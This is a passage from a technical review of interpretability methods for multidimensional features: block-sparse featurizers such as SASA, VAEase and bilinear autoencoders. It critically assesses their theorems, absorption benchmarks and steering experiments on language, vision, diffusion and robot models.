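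Dalili and Mahdavi extended the bound to superposition by adding the interference from other features to ε. If four features are active and their subspaces overlap by a cosine of up to 0.1, the effective error grows by 0.4r, and the bound drops from 30,800 directions to 10. The SAE may still need far more than 10 directions, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it does.

### Why an L1 penalty breaks up a basis

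The bound doesn't show which solution training tends to produce. To analyze the L1 penalty, Dalili and Mahdavi started from an SAE that already has the ideal basis, with s perpendicular latents and signed coefficients. Their loss was half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and they assumed the best possible code for every input.

Suppose a circle has radius 1 and λ is 0.1. The point at 45 degrees is (0.71, 0.71). The penalty shortens each coefficient by 0.1, so the code is (0.61, 0.61) and the loss is 0.131. A single latent pointing at 45 degrees would give a coefficient of 0.9 and a loss of 0.095. In s dimensions, the basis leaves an error of length λ√s wherever all its latents are active, while a single latent aligned with the point leaves an error of length λ.

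Adding any new direction within the subspace therefore lowers the average loss, as long as λ is below r/√s. If the SAE has a basis plus spare copies of its latents, rotating one copy by any amount towards the diagonal also lowers the loss, so the compact solution is not even a local minimum. The earlier calculation showed that an L1 penalty favours tiling a circle, and this result extends that to any number of dimensions.

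The first version of the paper, from June 2026, made the stronger claims that training converges to exponential tiling and that the L1 result explains the dilution Bhalla and colleagues had observed. Neither claim follows from the theorem. The proof assumes a fixed radius and a perfect encoder, and Michaud and colleagues found that trained ReLU SAEs stopped improving at about 2s latents when the radius varied. Bhalla and colleagues also saw dilution in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

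### A penalty on rank

Like the Vanilla variant of the block-sparse featurizer, SASA gives each block g its own encoder E_g and decoder D_g and keeps the k blocks with the longest codes. The difference is in the objective:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖D₁E₁‖\* + … + ‖D_G E_G‖\*)

The matrix D_gE_g maps an activation directly to the block's contribution. Its singular values measure how strongly it passes on each of a set of perpendicular directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, which is at most b. The nuclear norm, written ‖·‖\*, is the sum of the singular values. A block that projects activations exactly onto a plane has two singular values of 1, so its nuclear norm is 2. A block that passes on six dimensions unchanged has a nuclear norm of 6.

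The penalty acts on singular values much as an L1 penalty acts on coefficients, removing weak dimensions and shrinking strong ones a little. If a direction contributes an average squared length of v to the activations, the best singular value for it is 1 − λ/(2v), or zero if v is below λ/2. Like the group lasso penalty, the nuclear norm does not change under rotations within a block.

The penalty can't distinguish a weak dimension of a common feature from a strong dimension of a rare one, because v is an average over all activations, including those without the feature. For example, a circle of radius 1 that is present on 1 percent of tokens has a v of only 0.005 in each direction, so any λ above 0.01 removes it entirely.

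### What the theorems guarantee

A single block can reconstruct a feature exactly if b is at least s, because the encoder and decoder can project onto the feature's subspace. Another theorem assumes that every activation contains the same single feature, spread evenly over the whole sphere of radius r, and that SASA activates one block at a time. If λ is also between 0 and r²/s, every solution that optimizes the objective uses one block for all the points, and the block's map is a slightly shrunken projection onto the feature's subspace.

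For a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, one block reaches a loss of 0.19. If one block instead handles all points within 45 degrees of the first axis, on both sides of the origin, and another handles the rest, the lowest possible loss is 0.33, because each block still needs both dimensions and is penalized for them separately. Without the penalty, both arrangements would have a loss of zero, so the loss would not favour keeping the circle in one block. The Grassmannian variant has no such penalty, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found that it splits features, though their data had several features active at once.

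Real activations violate most of these assumptions. They contain many features, the radius varies, and weekdays cluster at seven places instead of filling the circle evenly. Training may also fail to reach an optimal solution. For the case of several active features, the first version of the paper refers to guarantees like those Eldar and Bölcskei proved. These assume a known dictionary, so they don't show that SASA would learn the right one.

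Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that SASA needs less data, which would help because collecting activations takes most of the time. For a million tokens on Mistral 7B, collecting them took 197 seconds, and the SAE's own computations took about 8. They proved that 128s² log(2d/δ)(r/ε)² activations are enough to estimate a feature's subspace with probability 1 − δ, once a single block holds it. A tiled dictionary of N latents needs roughly N log N activations before every latent has been active once.

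The formulas favour SASA only when features have many dimensions. For the six-dimensional feature in a 768-dimensional layer, with ε at a tenth of the radius and δ = 0.05, they give 4.8 million activations for SASA and about 320,000 for the tiled dictionary. SASA's figure becomes smaller at eight dimensions. The comparison is loose, because SASA's figure is enough for an accurate estimate, while the tiled dictionary's is only the minimum for using every latent.

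### Tests on artificial subspaces

To see when splitting happens, Dalili and Mahdavi generated activations from 256 features with 1 to 16 dimensions each, with four features active at a time. They trained TopK SAEs and SASA with 4,096 directions and turned off the rank penalty.

With 64 active latents, the TopK SAE used about two latents per dimension whatever the feature's size, one for each half of each axis. The total rose from 2.0 for one-dimensional features to 31.8 for 16-dimensional ones, so it did not grow exponentially. With 32 active latents, the total for 16-dimensional features jumped to 647, and the SAE explained only 47 percent of their variance. Results for features with up to 12 dimensions hardly changed. SASA with 32 active coordinates, in four blocks of eight, used 2.1 blocks for a 16-dimensional feature and explained 83 percent of its variance.

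This supports the covering argument that splitting becomes severe when too few active latents are available for a feature. It also counts against the idea that ordinary SAEs must always split such features. But for one-dimensional features, SASA with blocks of eight explained less of the variance than the TopK SAE did, at 92 percent compared with more than 99 percent.

A separate experiment tested the rank penalty on features with one to eight dimensions, using blocks of ten. Dalili and Mahdavi defined a block's effective rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 90 percent of the sum of all the squared singular values. The penalty lowered the effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones, while the explained variance fell from 98.3 to 97.2 percent. The change was in the right direction, but blocks for one-dimensional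 features still used about four dimensions.

### Splitting in GPT-2

On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three kinds of SAE, using the same number of directions, training tokens and active coordinates for each. SASA had 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 10, 20 or 40 blocks active.

Dalili and Mahdavi measured splitting by absorption, which occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words that begin with "s" may stay inactive on "snake" because a latent for snakes already encodes the first letter. They used a benchmark for first letters and added another for ten families of related concepts, with 4 to 16 members each. The table gives mean absorption in percent for dictionaries with 24,576 directions.

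| Benchmark | Active coordinates | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters | 60 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 10.7 |
| First letters | 120 | 21.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 11.3 |
| First letters | 240 | 23.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 | 21.5 |
| Concept families | 60 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 32.0 | 5.5 |
| Concept families | 120 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Concept families | 240 | 54.3 | 65.9 | 59.4 | 45.7 |

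SASA's advantage on concept families is large when few blocks are active. It had the lowest family absorption in all nine combinations of three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, though in one of them by only half a percentage point. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which counts a six-dimensional block as one unit, the same as a single latent. On the first-letter benchmark, which scores individual coordinates in both designs, SASA did best in only four of the nine combinations.

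The first version of the paper reported a larger gap for first letters, with 6.6 percent for SASA and 37.2 percent for a published ReLU SAE. But the ReLU SAE had no blocks and also differed in its sparsity rule and training. A TopK SAE in the same version had 11.4 percent.

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the units that identify a family can tell its members apart. With 120 active coordinates, a classifier identified the member 86.2 percent of the time from one SASA block, and 68.9 percent of the time from up to six latents of the best SAE. With 24 coordinates, the figures were 94.8 and 86.7 percent. However, a unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. If an SAE had one latent for each weekday, none would normally qualify, even though together they would identify the day perfectly. The test therefore shows that SASA keeps this information together,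 but it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs lose it.

SASA's reconstruction was worse than the TopK SAE's. With 12,288 directions and 60 active coordinates, SASA recovered 97.3 percent of the language model's loss, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.2 percent. Block size affects the trade-off between reconstruction and family absorption. At the same sparsity, blocks of two recovered 98.2 percent of the loss but had a family absorption of 29.2 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for blocks of six.

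Individual blocks were about as easy to describe as latents. In the first version of the paper, a language model used descriptions of the units to predict where they would be active, and scored 0.833 for SASA, 0.831 for TopK and 0.840 for BatchTopK.

The Mistral 7B experiment compared SASA with the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained. SASA had half as many directions and half as much training data, but it explained 98.6 percent of the variance with 80 active coordinates, while the SAE explained 96.7 percent with 285. The SAE used an L1 penalty, so the different sparsity rule may account for much of the improvement.

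### A block for time and a test of steering

One block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues had found these concepts in separate groups of latents, with 9 for days, 16 for months and 10 for years. The block's six directions describe the concepts more compactly, but they combine features that Engels and colleagues would count as separate, because a token rarely names a day and a month at once. The block seems to represent time in general and to contain the individual cycles within it.

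Principal component analysis of the block's codes separates the categories. The evidence for a circle of months is weaker, because Dalili and Mahdavi fitted the plotted projection to evenly spaced calendar positions. They acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates within it, and that their analysis often relied on manual inspection.

They tested steering on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using blocks of eight directions. Each prompt repeated a sentence and stopped before its last word, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". In one test, they replaced the first weekday with an unrelated noun and added the weekday block's average contribution to the activation at that word. At twice the normal strength, this raised the total probability of weekday names from 5.0 to 80.1 percent. The same procedure with month names raised their total probability from 5.6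 to 78.7 percent. With vectors of the same length from the next-best block for each concept, the probability reached only 11.3 percent for weekdays and 7.2 percent for months.

Removing the block's subspace from the original prompts lowered the probability of weekday names from 90.0 to 45.2 percent and that of month names from 86.1 to 40.9 percent. Removing other subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The blocks clearly affect the model's output, but much of the information must also lie outside them.

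These experiments don't test whether the model uses the shape inside a block. The added vector is a single direction, as in ordinary steering, and the score counts any weekday as a success. A better test would be to move the code from Monday's position to Thursday's, as Engels and colleagues did with their circle.

### Whether blocks suit language

Fel and colleagues developed their block-sparse designs on image models. They suspect that blocks are the wrong prior for language, but report no experiment to support this. Their suspicion is based partly on *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which examines what SAEs assume about sequences.

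According to Lubana and colleagues, an SAE treats the concepts at one token as independent of those at earlier tokens, which implies that the concepts' statistics stay the same throughout a text. In language model activations, however, the number of dimensions that concepts occupy grows systematically, and the correlations between concepts depend on context. Lubana and colleagues therefore divide each activation into a part predictable from the preceding text and a residual that contains new information.

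Like an ordinary SAE, SASA assumes that the number of active features is the same at every token. It activates k blocks whether the token is the second in a text or the five-hundredth. In a long recipe, the topic of cooking is predictable at almost every token, but SASA must either use one of its k blocks for it each time or leave it out. If more concepts accumulate as the text goes on, a k that suits the beginning will be too small later.

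The objection is plausible, but it also applies to ordinary SAEs, so it is no reason to prefer single latents to blocks. SASA's results do not resolve it. First letters, weekdays and months depend mostly on the current word, so context should matter least for these features. A harder test would use features that persist over many tokens and may depend on something said much earlier, such as the topic of a passage or the identity of the speaker.

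SASA's weaker reconstruction on GPT-2 doesn't settle the matter either. The cause could be a poor fit to the structure of language or a large number of one-dimensional features, which wasted block capacity in the artificial tests. GPT-2's activations have some local low-dimensional structure. When Dalili and Mahdavi divided them into 256 clusters and kept 16 principal components in each, those components explained 84.0 percent of the variance in new activations, compared with 74.5 percent for 256 components shared by all the data. This result is at least as consistent with a mixture of factor analyzers as with a sum of blocks, and it doesn't show how activations change over time.

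Block sparsity can also be combined with a model of context. One could first subtract the part of each activation that is predictable from the preceding text, then train a block-sparse featurizer on what remains, where a fixed number of active blocks might be a more reasonable assumption.

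## Units that are curved or quadratic: VAEase and bilinear autoencoders

A block that represents a circle can also produce any other point in the circle's plane. Given the activation (1.3, 0), it returns (1.3, 0), whereas a decoder that turned an angle t into (cos t, sin t) would return (1, 0), the nearest point on the circle. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that only a nonlinear decoder can follow the curve this way.

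The block's extra freedom is sometimes useful. The radius of a weekday circle varies with the feature's intensity, so the value 1.3 may carry information that the stricter decoder would discard. A curved decoder is more useful when a feature bends through many dimensions, because a block needs a direction for each dimension.

### A variational autoencoder with a gate

VAEase is a modified variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder of a VAE gives each latent j a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ instead of a single value. The model then draws zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from these noisy values. Up to a constant, training minimises the average of

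loss = ‖x − x̂‖²/(2γ) + (d/2) log γ + ½ × sum of (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1) over all latents

Training adjusts γ, the model's estimate of the error variance, along with the other parameters. The last term is zero for a latent with μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1, which is pure noise. For a latent with μⱼ = 1 and σⱼ = 0.1, the term is about 2.3, and reducing σⱼ to 0.01 adds another 2.3. Latents that don't improve the reconstruction enough to offset this penalty turn into noise, so a VAE is sparse in the sense that only some of its latents carry information.

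The noise causes a problem, however. A linear decoder must give an inactive latent a weight of zero, or the noise would spoil the reconstruction. Since the weights are the same for every input, the latent is then useless for all of them. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, solved this by multiplying each latent by a gate before it reaches the decoder:

z̃ⱼ = (1 − σⱼ)zⱼ

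The decoder receives exactly zero from a latent with σⱼ = 1, whatever the noise was, and 90 percent of the value from a latent with σⱼ = 0.1, which it can easily scale back up. A latent can therefore be active on one input and inactive on the next, as in an ordinary SAE. The gate needs no parameters beyond those of a VAE, and the loss has no penalty weight to tune. Lu and colleagues warn against giving the decoder the σⱼ as extra inputs, because it could then reconstruct the activation from them without using the latents.

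### Data on a union of manifolds

Lu and colleagues proved that VAEase can find the dimensions of several manifolds at once. Suppose every data point lies on one of several manifolds, with intrinsic dimensions r₁, r₂ and so on, and the model has at least r₁ + r₂ + … latents. As γ approaches zero, the best solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, and almost every point on manifold i has exactly rᵢ active latents. An ordinary VAE can't always do this, and tends to use the same r₁ + r₂ + … latents for every point.

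The theorem also assumes that a smooth, invertible map can flatten each manifold into ordinary space of the same dimension, and that the encoder and decoder are continuous, with a limit on how fast their outputs can change. A circle does not meet the first condition. Any continuous real-valued function on a circle has the same value at some pair of opposite points, so a single latent would have the same value at two different positions. VAEase would therefore need two active latents for the weekday circle, the same number of coordinates that a block uses.

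A more serious limitation is that each point belongs to one manifold, as in a mixture of factor analyzers. One could treat every combination of features as its own manifold, but with 128 one-dimensional features, four of them active at a time, the theorem would require about 43 million latents. A much smaller VAEase might still work on such data, since a linear decoder adds up latents as an SAE does, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

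The theorem describes the best solutions, but training may not find them. Lu and colleagues analyze a very simple case, in which the decoder's directions are fixed and perpendicular, there are as many latents as dimensions, and the model fits a single data point. The VAEase loss then has one minimum, apart from changes of sign, while an SAE with a standard sparsity penalty can have 2ᵈ local minima. This suggests that VAEase may be easier to train, but neither result shows how hard it is to train on real activations with many more latents than dimensions.

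Adding noise to an SAE can hurt its performance. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) tested a different design, which adds noise to the latents and then selects the k largest. On a one-layer language model, adding noise reduced the explained variance from 90 percent to about 33 percent. When the same token went through the model twice, the two sets of selected latents overlapped only slightly more than random sets would. VAEase has no such selection step, so it may not fail in this way.

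### How many latents VAEase uses

Lu and colleagues first tested VAEase on artificial data with known dimensions. One dataset contained three flat subspaces with four dimensions each, and the other contained four curved manifolds made by passing random numbers through small neural networks. They used linear decoders for the flat subspaces and nonlinear decoders for the curved manifolds. The table shows how many latents each method used on each manifold.

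| Method | Flat subspaces | Curved manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| True dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

The TopK SAE activated only four latents per point on the flat subspaces, but different ones in different places. VAEase used nearly the same small set everywhere on a manifold, as we would want from a single unit.

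On photographs of clothing (FashionMNIST), VAEase used 12.4 latents on average, while the TopK SAE used 15 and had a slightly smaller error. In another test, the researchers generated each image of a digit from 16 random numbers, so the images could have at most 16 intrinsic dimensions. VAEase estimated 14.9, while two methods based on diffusion models estimated 106 and 170.

VAEase also outperformed a TopK SAE on about two million activations from a Pythia language model, with a reconstruction error of 39.5 using 22.5 active latents, compared with 45.1 using 30. But the decoder was linear in this test, so each latent was a single direction rather than a curved unit. The model also had only 300 latents for 512 dimensions, far fewer than a typical SAE. The result supports the gate as a way to make latents sparse. Lu and colleagues say explaining language models was outside the scope of their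 work, and they did not examine what the latents represent.

VAEase has no built-in groups of latents, so anyone looking for a weekday unit would still have to group the latents after training. The theorem fixes how many latents are active on each manifold but not which ones. In the solution Lu and colleagues construct for their proof, every manifold has its own latents, but other solutions could share them. On handwritten digits (MNIST), about 16 latents were active per image, and the active sets differed by an average of only 0.49 latents between different digits and 0.31 between images of the same digit. Almost all digits therefore used the same latents, and the digit must have been encoded mainly in their values. The differences were larger on the clothing images, at 2.11 latents between categories and 0.68 within them.

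### Describing a circle with a quadratic latent

Bilinear autoencoders instead describe a shape by an equation. For example, the circle of radius 1 around the origin consists of the points where x² + y² = 1. A latent that computes z = x² + y² has the value 1 everywhere on this circle, 0 at its centre and 4 at radius 2. An ordinary latent can't do this, because its inner product with the activation is constant only along straight lines in the plane.

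In general, a quadratic latent computes

z = xᵀWx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

where x is now the whole activation and W is a symmetric matrix. The perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … are the eigenvectors of W, and the numbers λ₁, λ₂, … are its eigenvalues. The circle has two eigenvalues of 1, and all the others are zero. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues show which subspace the latent uses, and the eigenvalues show the shape. For example, eigenvalues of 1 and ¼ give the ellipse x² + y²/4 = 1.

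For a circle, this adds little to a block, because x² + y² is the squared length of the block's code. It adds more for other shapes. Eigenvalues of 1, 1 and −1 give the cone x² + y² − w² = 0, where w is a third coordinate. A weekday circle whose radius grows with intensity has approximately this shape. No rule based only on the length of a code can separate a cone from the space around it.

### Reconstructing products

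A quadratic latent has the same value at x and −x, so quadratic latents alone can't reconstruct x. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, therefore trained their autoencoder to reconstruct the table of all products of two coordinates. For the point (0.6, 0.8), the table contains 0.36, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.64. The basic latents each multiply two inner products,

zᵢ = (lᵢ · x)(rᵢ · x)

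and the decoder uses the same weights as the encoder. Each latent is quadratic in x but linear in the table, so the model is a linear autoencoder for products.

An activation with 1,024 dimensions has more than a million products, but training never has to compute the table. The squared error is

error = sum of Kᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all i and j − 2 × sum of zᵢ² + ‖x‖⁴, with Kᵢⱼ = (lᵢ · lⱼ)(rᵢ · rⱼ)

which requires only inner products of ordinary vectors. The computation grows with the square of the number of latents, because it involves every pair.

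Dooms and Gauderis penalized how evenly a latent's activity is spread over a batch of inputs, instead of using an L1 penalty. Their measure is 0 if the latent responds to a single input and 1 if it responds equally to all of them. Doubling all the latent's values doesn't change the measure, so the penalty doesn't shrink the latents. It also doesn't set them to exactly zero.

A basic latent involves at most two directions. To find larger shapes, the researchers added a bottleneck that forces 16,384 latents through 2,048 mixtures. Latents that the bottleneck combines strongly are likely to belong together. They summed about ten such latents into one composite, which is also quadratic. They then plotted activations in the space of the composite's three most important eigenvectors.

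### Shapes in Qwen models

In layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for shades of meaning of "new". They inspected about 50 candidates, and roughly half showed some nonlinear structure. They acknowledge that they spent about an hour filtering and displayed the most interesting ones. Their method also produced interpretable latents for GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, though the reconstruction error was about 20 percent higher.

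The off-centre circle shows a limitation of the equations. In its own plane, a circle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0) has the equation x² + y² − 4x + 3 = 0, and the quadratic latents have no linear terms like −4x. The researchers found the circle by projecting activations onto a flat three-dimensional space and looking at the plot. They used the composite to decide where to look, but its equation did not have to match the curve.

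Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) built the grouping into the model in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Each of the model's 8,192 latents is a composite of a few basic latents, selected during training from a shared set of 16,384. On Qwen 3.5 0.8B, these composites reconstructed the products better than single squared inner products did. Latents with no limit on mixing did better still, but most of them involved many dimensions, whereas five dimensions captured most of the structure in most composites. The pattern was similar for small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models.

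Some composites arrange meanings in an understandable way. One places "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another gives opposite signs to "in" before a time and "in" before a place. Many others are simply a line or a cone, and some contain unrelated features that happen to share a subspace.

### Comparison with blocks

The main advantage of bilinear autoencoders is that one can analyse them from their weights. A latent's eigenvectors and eigenvalues describe it completely without any input data, and the sum of two quadratic latents is another quadratic latent. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used this property to study network layers directly. Weight-based analysis also allows an exact comparison of two autoencoders. Dooms and colleagues found that models with similar sparsity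 penalties agreed by more than 90 percent as a whole, but their individual latents, which are the units someone would want to name, agreed by only 15 to 50 percent.

A single composite of two directions can't capture a circle in the sense that Bhalla and colleagues defined, although Dooms and colleagues say it can. The definition requires the latents to reconstruct every point, but on a circle of radius 1, the latent x² + y² is always 1, so it has no information about the angle. Its reconstruction of the product table is the same everywhere and misses half of the table's squared size. Reconstructing the products exactly takes three latents, for x², xy and y², and even these have the same values at opposite points. A block needs only two coordinates to distinguish every point on the circle.

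Quadratic latents' confusion of opposite directions also matters for features that aren't circular. Dooms and colleagues consider this confusion an advantage when both directions along a line represent the same concept. But in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, opposite directions represented different features, which quadratic latents would merge.

Products also make superposition harder to untangle. If an activation is the sum of two features p and q, its product table contains the products within p, those within q, and the cross products between them. With four perpendicular features of equal length, cross products make up three quarters of the table's squared size. A bilinear autoencoder must therefore represent pairs of features as well as the features themselves. This may be one reason why Dooms and Gauderis needed more than 500 active latents for competitive reconstructions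 when they tried a TopK rule. Their bilinear models mostly reconstructed the products better than ordinary SAEs did, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the SAEs had only 32 or 50 active latents and were trained to reconstruct the activation itself.

A VAEase with a nonlinear decoder has a related problem because the decoder can combine the active latents in any way. One feature's contribution may therefore depend on which others are present, whereas a block's contribution is always a separate vector.

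How many coordinates a curved unit could save depends on how many dimensions real features span. Fel and colleagues expect features to span few dimensions, because features that are active together interfere if their subspaces don't fit side by side. A flat block would then waste few coordinates. Dooms and colleagues infer instead that manifolds spread over many more dimensions than they need, because the version of their autoencoder with unlimited mixing reconstructs better than the composite version. That evidence is weak, because the unlimited version has about 134 million mixing weights and the composite version only about 134,000, so the unlimited version should reconstruct better however many dimensions the manifolds span.

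Nobody has yet shown that a language model uses the shapes that bilinear autoencoders find, and both papers leave interventions to future work. Dooms and colleagues suggest that a latent's equation could keep an activation on the manifold during steering. Rotating a block's code at a fixed length already does this for a circle, so the equation would be most useful for shapes such as cones and hyperboloids.

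## What block-sparse featurizers found in trained models

Researchers have tested block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) on trained networks more thoroughly than the curved and quadratic designs, and some of the tests include interventions. Most of this work concerns vision. Fel and colleagues started with InceptionV1, an image classifier whose representation of curves earlier researchers had mapped, then studied DINOv3 and the image generator SDXL.

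### One block for every curve orientation

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues described a small group of neurons in InceptionV1's early layers that respond to curved lines, each to a different orientation. Their orientations spanned the full circle, with gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton trained SAEs on the early layers and reported latents that filled most of the gaps. Each latent still responded to only a narrow range of orientations, so the SAE divided the circle among separate units, as the neurons did, but more finely.

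Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with b = 16 and fed InceptionV1 images of artificial curves at orientations from 0 to 360 degrees. A single block was active at every orientation, and its contribution traced one closed loop.

With the whole loop in one block, the researchers could examine its shape. If m(θ) is the block's contribution at orientation θ, one can write it as a sum of harmonics:

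m(θ) = m₀ + (p₁ cos θ + q₁ sin θ) + (p₂ cos 2θ + q₂ sin 2θ) + (p₃ cos 3θ + q₃ sin 3θ) + …

Here m₀ is the average contribution, and the p's and q's are fixed vectors in activation space. Each pair of brackets contains one harmonic, which moves around a loop in its own plane. While the curve in the picture makes one full turn, the first harmonic goes around its loop once, the second twice and the third three times. The second harmonic therefore repeats every 180 degrees, and the third every 120 degrees.

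The first harmonic accounts for 59 percent of the loop's variance, the second for 18 percent, the third for 12 percent and all the others for 11 percent. If the loop were a simple circle, the first would account for all of it. Fel and colleagues connect this to a 2020 observation by Olah and colleagues that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. A neuron's response is one coordinate of the activation, so these neurons lie along directions that contain the second harmonic but not the first.

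Any loop has a Fourier decomposition, so the higher harmonics could in principle come from noise or from the BSF. To rule this out, the researchers kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total variance, and passed the result through the same trained block. The second and third harmonics then each contained 0.04 percent of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real data. Without the noise, they contained none, so the block does not create harmonics itself. The second and third harmonics made up even more of the network's own response, at 26 and 17 percent.

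The harmonics are therefore real, but their meaning is less clear. In a blog post on the work, Fel and colleagues call them symmetries that the model has learned. A simpler explanation is that the harmonics may just be another description of the narrow responses that Cammarata and colleagues found. Evenly spaced neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations also produce a series of harmonics, and narrower ranges put more of the variance into the higher ones. The null test can't distinguish these explanations because its noise has no smooth structure.

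The result also shows that a simple feature can take up several dimensions. Orientation is a single number, but each harmonic needs two dimensions. If the harmonics lie in perpendicular planes and vary equally in both directions, a block with b = 2 can explain at most 59 percent of the variance, and one with b = 6 can explain 89 percent. The stable rank of such a loop would be only about 3.4. So the average stable rank of about 3 in DINOv3 doesn't mean that blocks of three directions are large enough for its features.

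### Objects, parts and lighting in DINOv3

Most of the examples come from a Grassmannian BSF with b = 3 that Fel and colleagues trained on final-layer patch activations from DINOv3, which divides each picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. One block responds to arches, in viaducts as well as in churches, and positions within the block correspond to places on the arch from its base to its top. Another responds to hands holding an object, with positions running from the wrist to the fingertips. A third represents both cabbage and cauliflower. When the researchers synthesised pictures to match points along a path through this block, leaves gradually turned into florets.

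To test more systematically whether blocks match concepts, the researchers looked for the single block that best detects each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each block and class, they fitted a direction within the block, scored each image by the largest projection onto that direction among its 196 patches, and chose the threshold with the best F1. Blocks outperformed SAE latents at every sparsity level, and the gap widened as the block dimension b grew. Some of this advantage comes from the test, because a block with b = 4 has four dimensions in which to fit the direction to the class labels, whereas a latent has only one direction.

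Blocks also produced smoother maps. For each picture, the researchers took the eight strongest units, mapped how strongly each responded across the grid, and added up the differences between neighbouring patches. With k = 64, the maps were about five times smoother at b = 4 than at b = 1. We would expect this if a block represents a whole feature. If a circular feature is at 0, 45 and 90 degrees on three neighbouring patches, the length of the block's code is 1 on all three, while a latent along the first axis falls from 1 to 0.71 to 0. But smoothness alone doesn't show that a block represents a single concept, because a block that combined several neighbouring objects could also have a smooth map.

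To compare blocks with a known physical quantity, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They then ranked blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all twelve objects. Of the two blocks that stood out, one followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object and the other followed the amount of cast shadow. Both were active on every object, so they don't depend on a particular shape. The length of the sunlight block's code followed the true brightness as the sun moved around the object, at every height from 15 to 90 degrees.

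This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from objects, but weaker evidence that blocks work better than individual latents. The length of a block's code is one number, which a single latent might also track. Fel and colleagues say that an SAE would split lighting among many latents, but they report no SAE results for the same renderings. They also tested the blocks on the same objects they had used to select them, and new objects would have been a stricter test.

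The researchers compared the codes with DINOv3's raw activations as inputs for other tasks by training linear classifiers and regressions on each. The codes did better than the raw activations at classifying images but only approached them at segmenting images and estimating depth. The researchers' claim that a BSF can improve performance on later tasks therefore holds only for classification. More active blocks helped on all three tasks. The lost detail may explain part of the gap for depth estimation, which also suffered most when the researchers coarsened the raw activations.

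### Steering within a block in SDXL

The results for InceptionV1 and DINOv3 only describe activations. To see what happens when activations are changed, Fel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates a picture from a text prompt by starting with noise and removing it step by step. They trained a Grassmannian BSF on SDXL's activations and found a block with b = 16 for pretzels. They then prompted SDXL for a pretzel and ran four denoising steps while holding the block at a value chosen from codes that had actually occurred. Different values produced pretzels with different twists, braids and knots.

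The codes in such a block form a curved cloud, so moving in a straight line can lead to values that never occur. Fel and colleagues followed the cloud with a Kohonen map, which is a flat grid of points that training bends to fit the data:

1. Place the grid points in the block's space.
2. Pick a code from the data and find the grid point closest to it.
3. Move that point and its neighbours on the grid towards the code.
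4. Repeat with many codes, with smaller moves over time.

Neighbouring points on the grid are close together in the block's space, and the grid covers the regions where codes are common. The researchers set the block to each grid point and generated one picture per point, for prompts about hats, men and coffee. Neighbouring pictures were similar. Hats changed gradually in brim, crown and orientation, and cups of coffee changed in milk pattern, spoon position and cup design. The grid's two axes had no meaning of their own, so someone who wants a wider brim has to search the grid for it.

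The pictures show that the blocks affect what SDXL draws, but how well this steering works is unknown. Fel and colleagues argue that staying where codes are common keeps the pictures natural. They say one could compute whether it does, but they treat the answer as evident from their assumptions. They report no score for image quality or for how well the pictures match the prompt. They also say that SAE directions can't follow the curve, but they don't measure how steering with blocks compares to steering with SAE directions, or how the Kohonen map compares to a straight path.

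### Steering robots with blocks and latents

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) with SAEs on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current state into movements. The researchers trained Vanilla BSFs with block size b = 3 on about 52 million activations from 45,344 recorded episodes. They trained the SAEs on the same data with the same code, and the only difference in design was the block size, b = 1.

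Some blocks resembled those in DINOv3. One responded to containers in both the camera images and the instruction, and represented different kinds of container in different parts of the block. Another tracked the position of the robot's hand, although the model receives joint angles rather than the hand's position. Blocks with 16 dimensions had an average stable rank of about 5.3 in MolmoAct2, compared with about 3 in DINOv3. The range of two to four dimensions that Fel and colleagues reported therefore does not hold for all trained networks, or even for all networks that process images.

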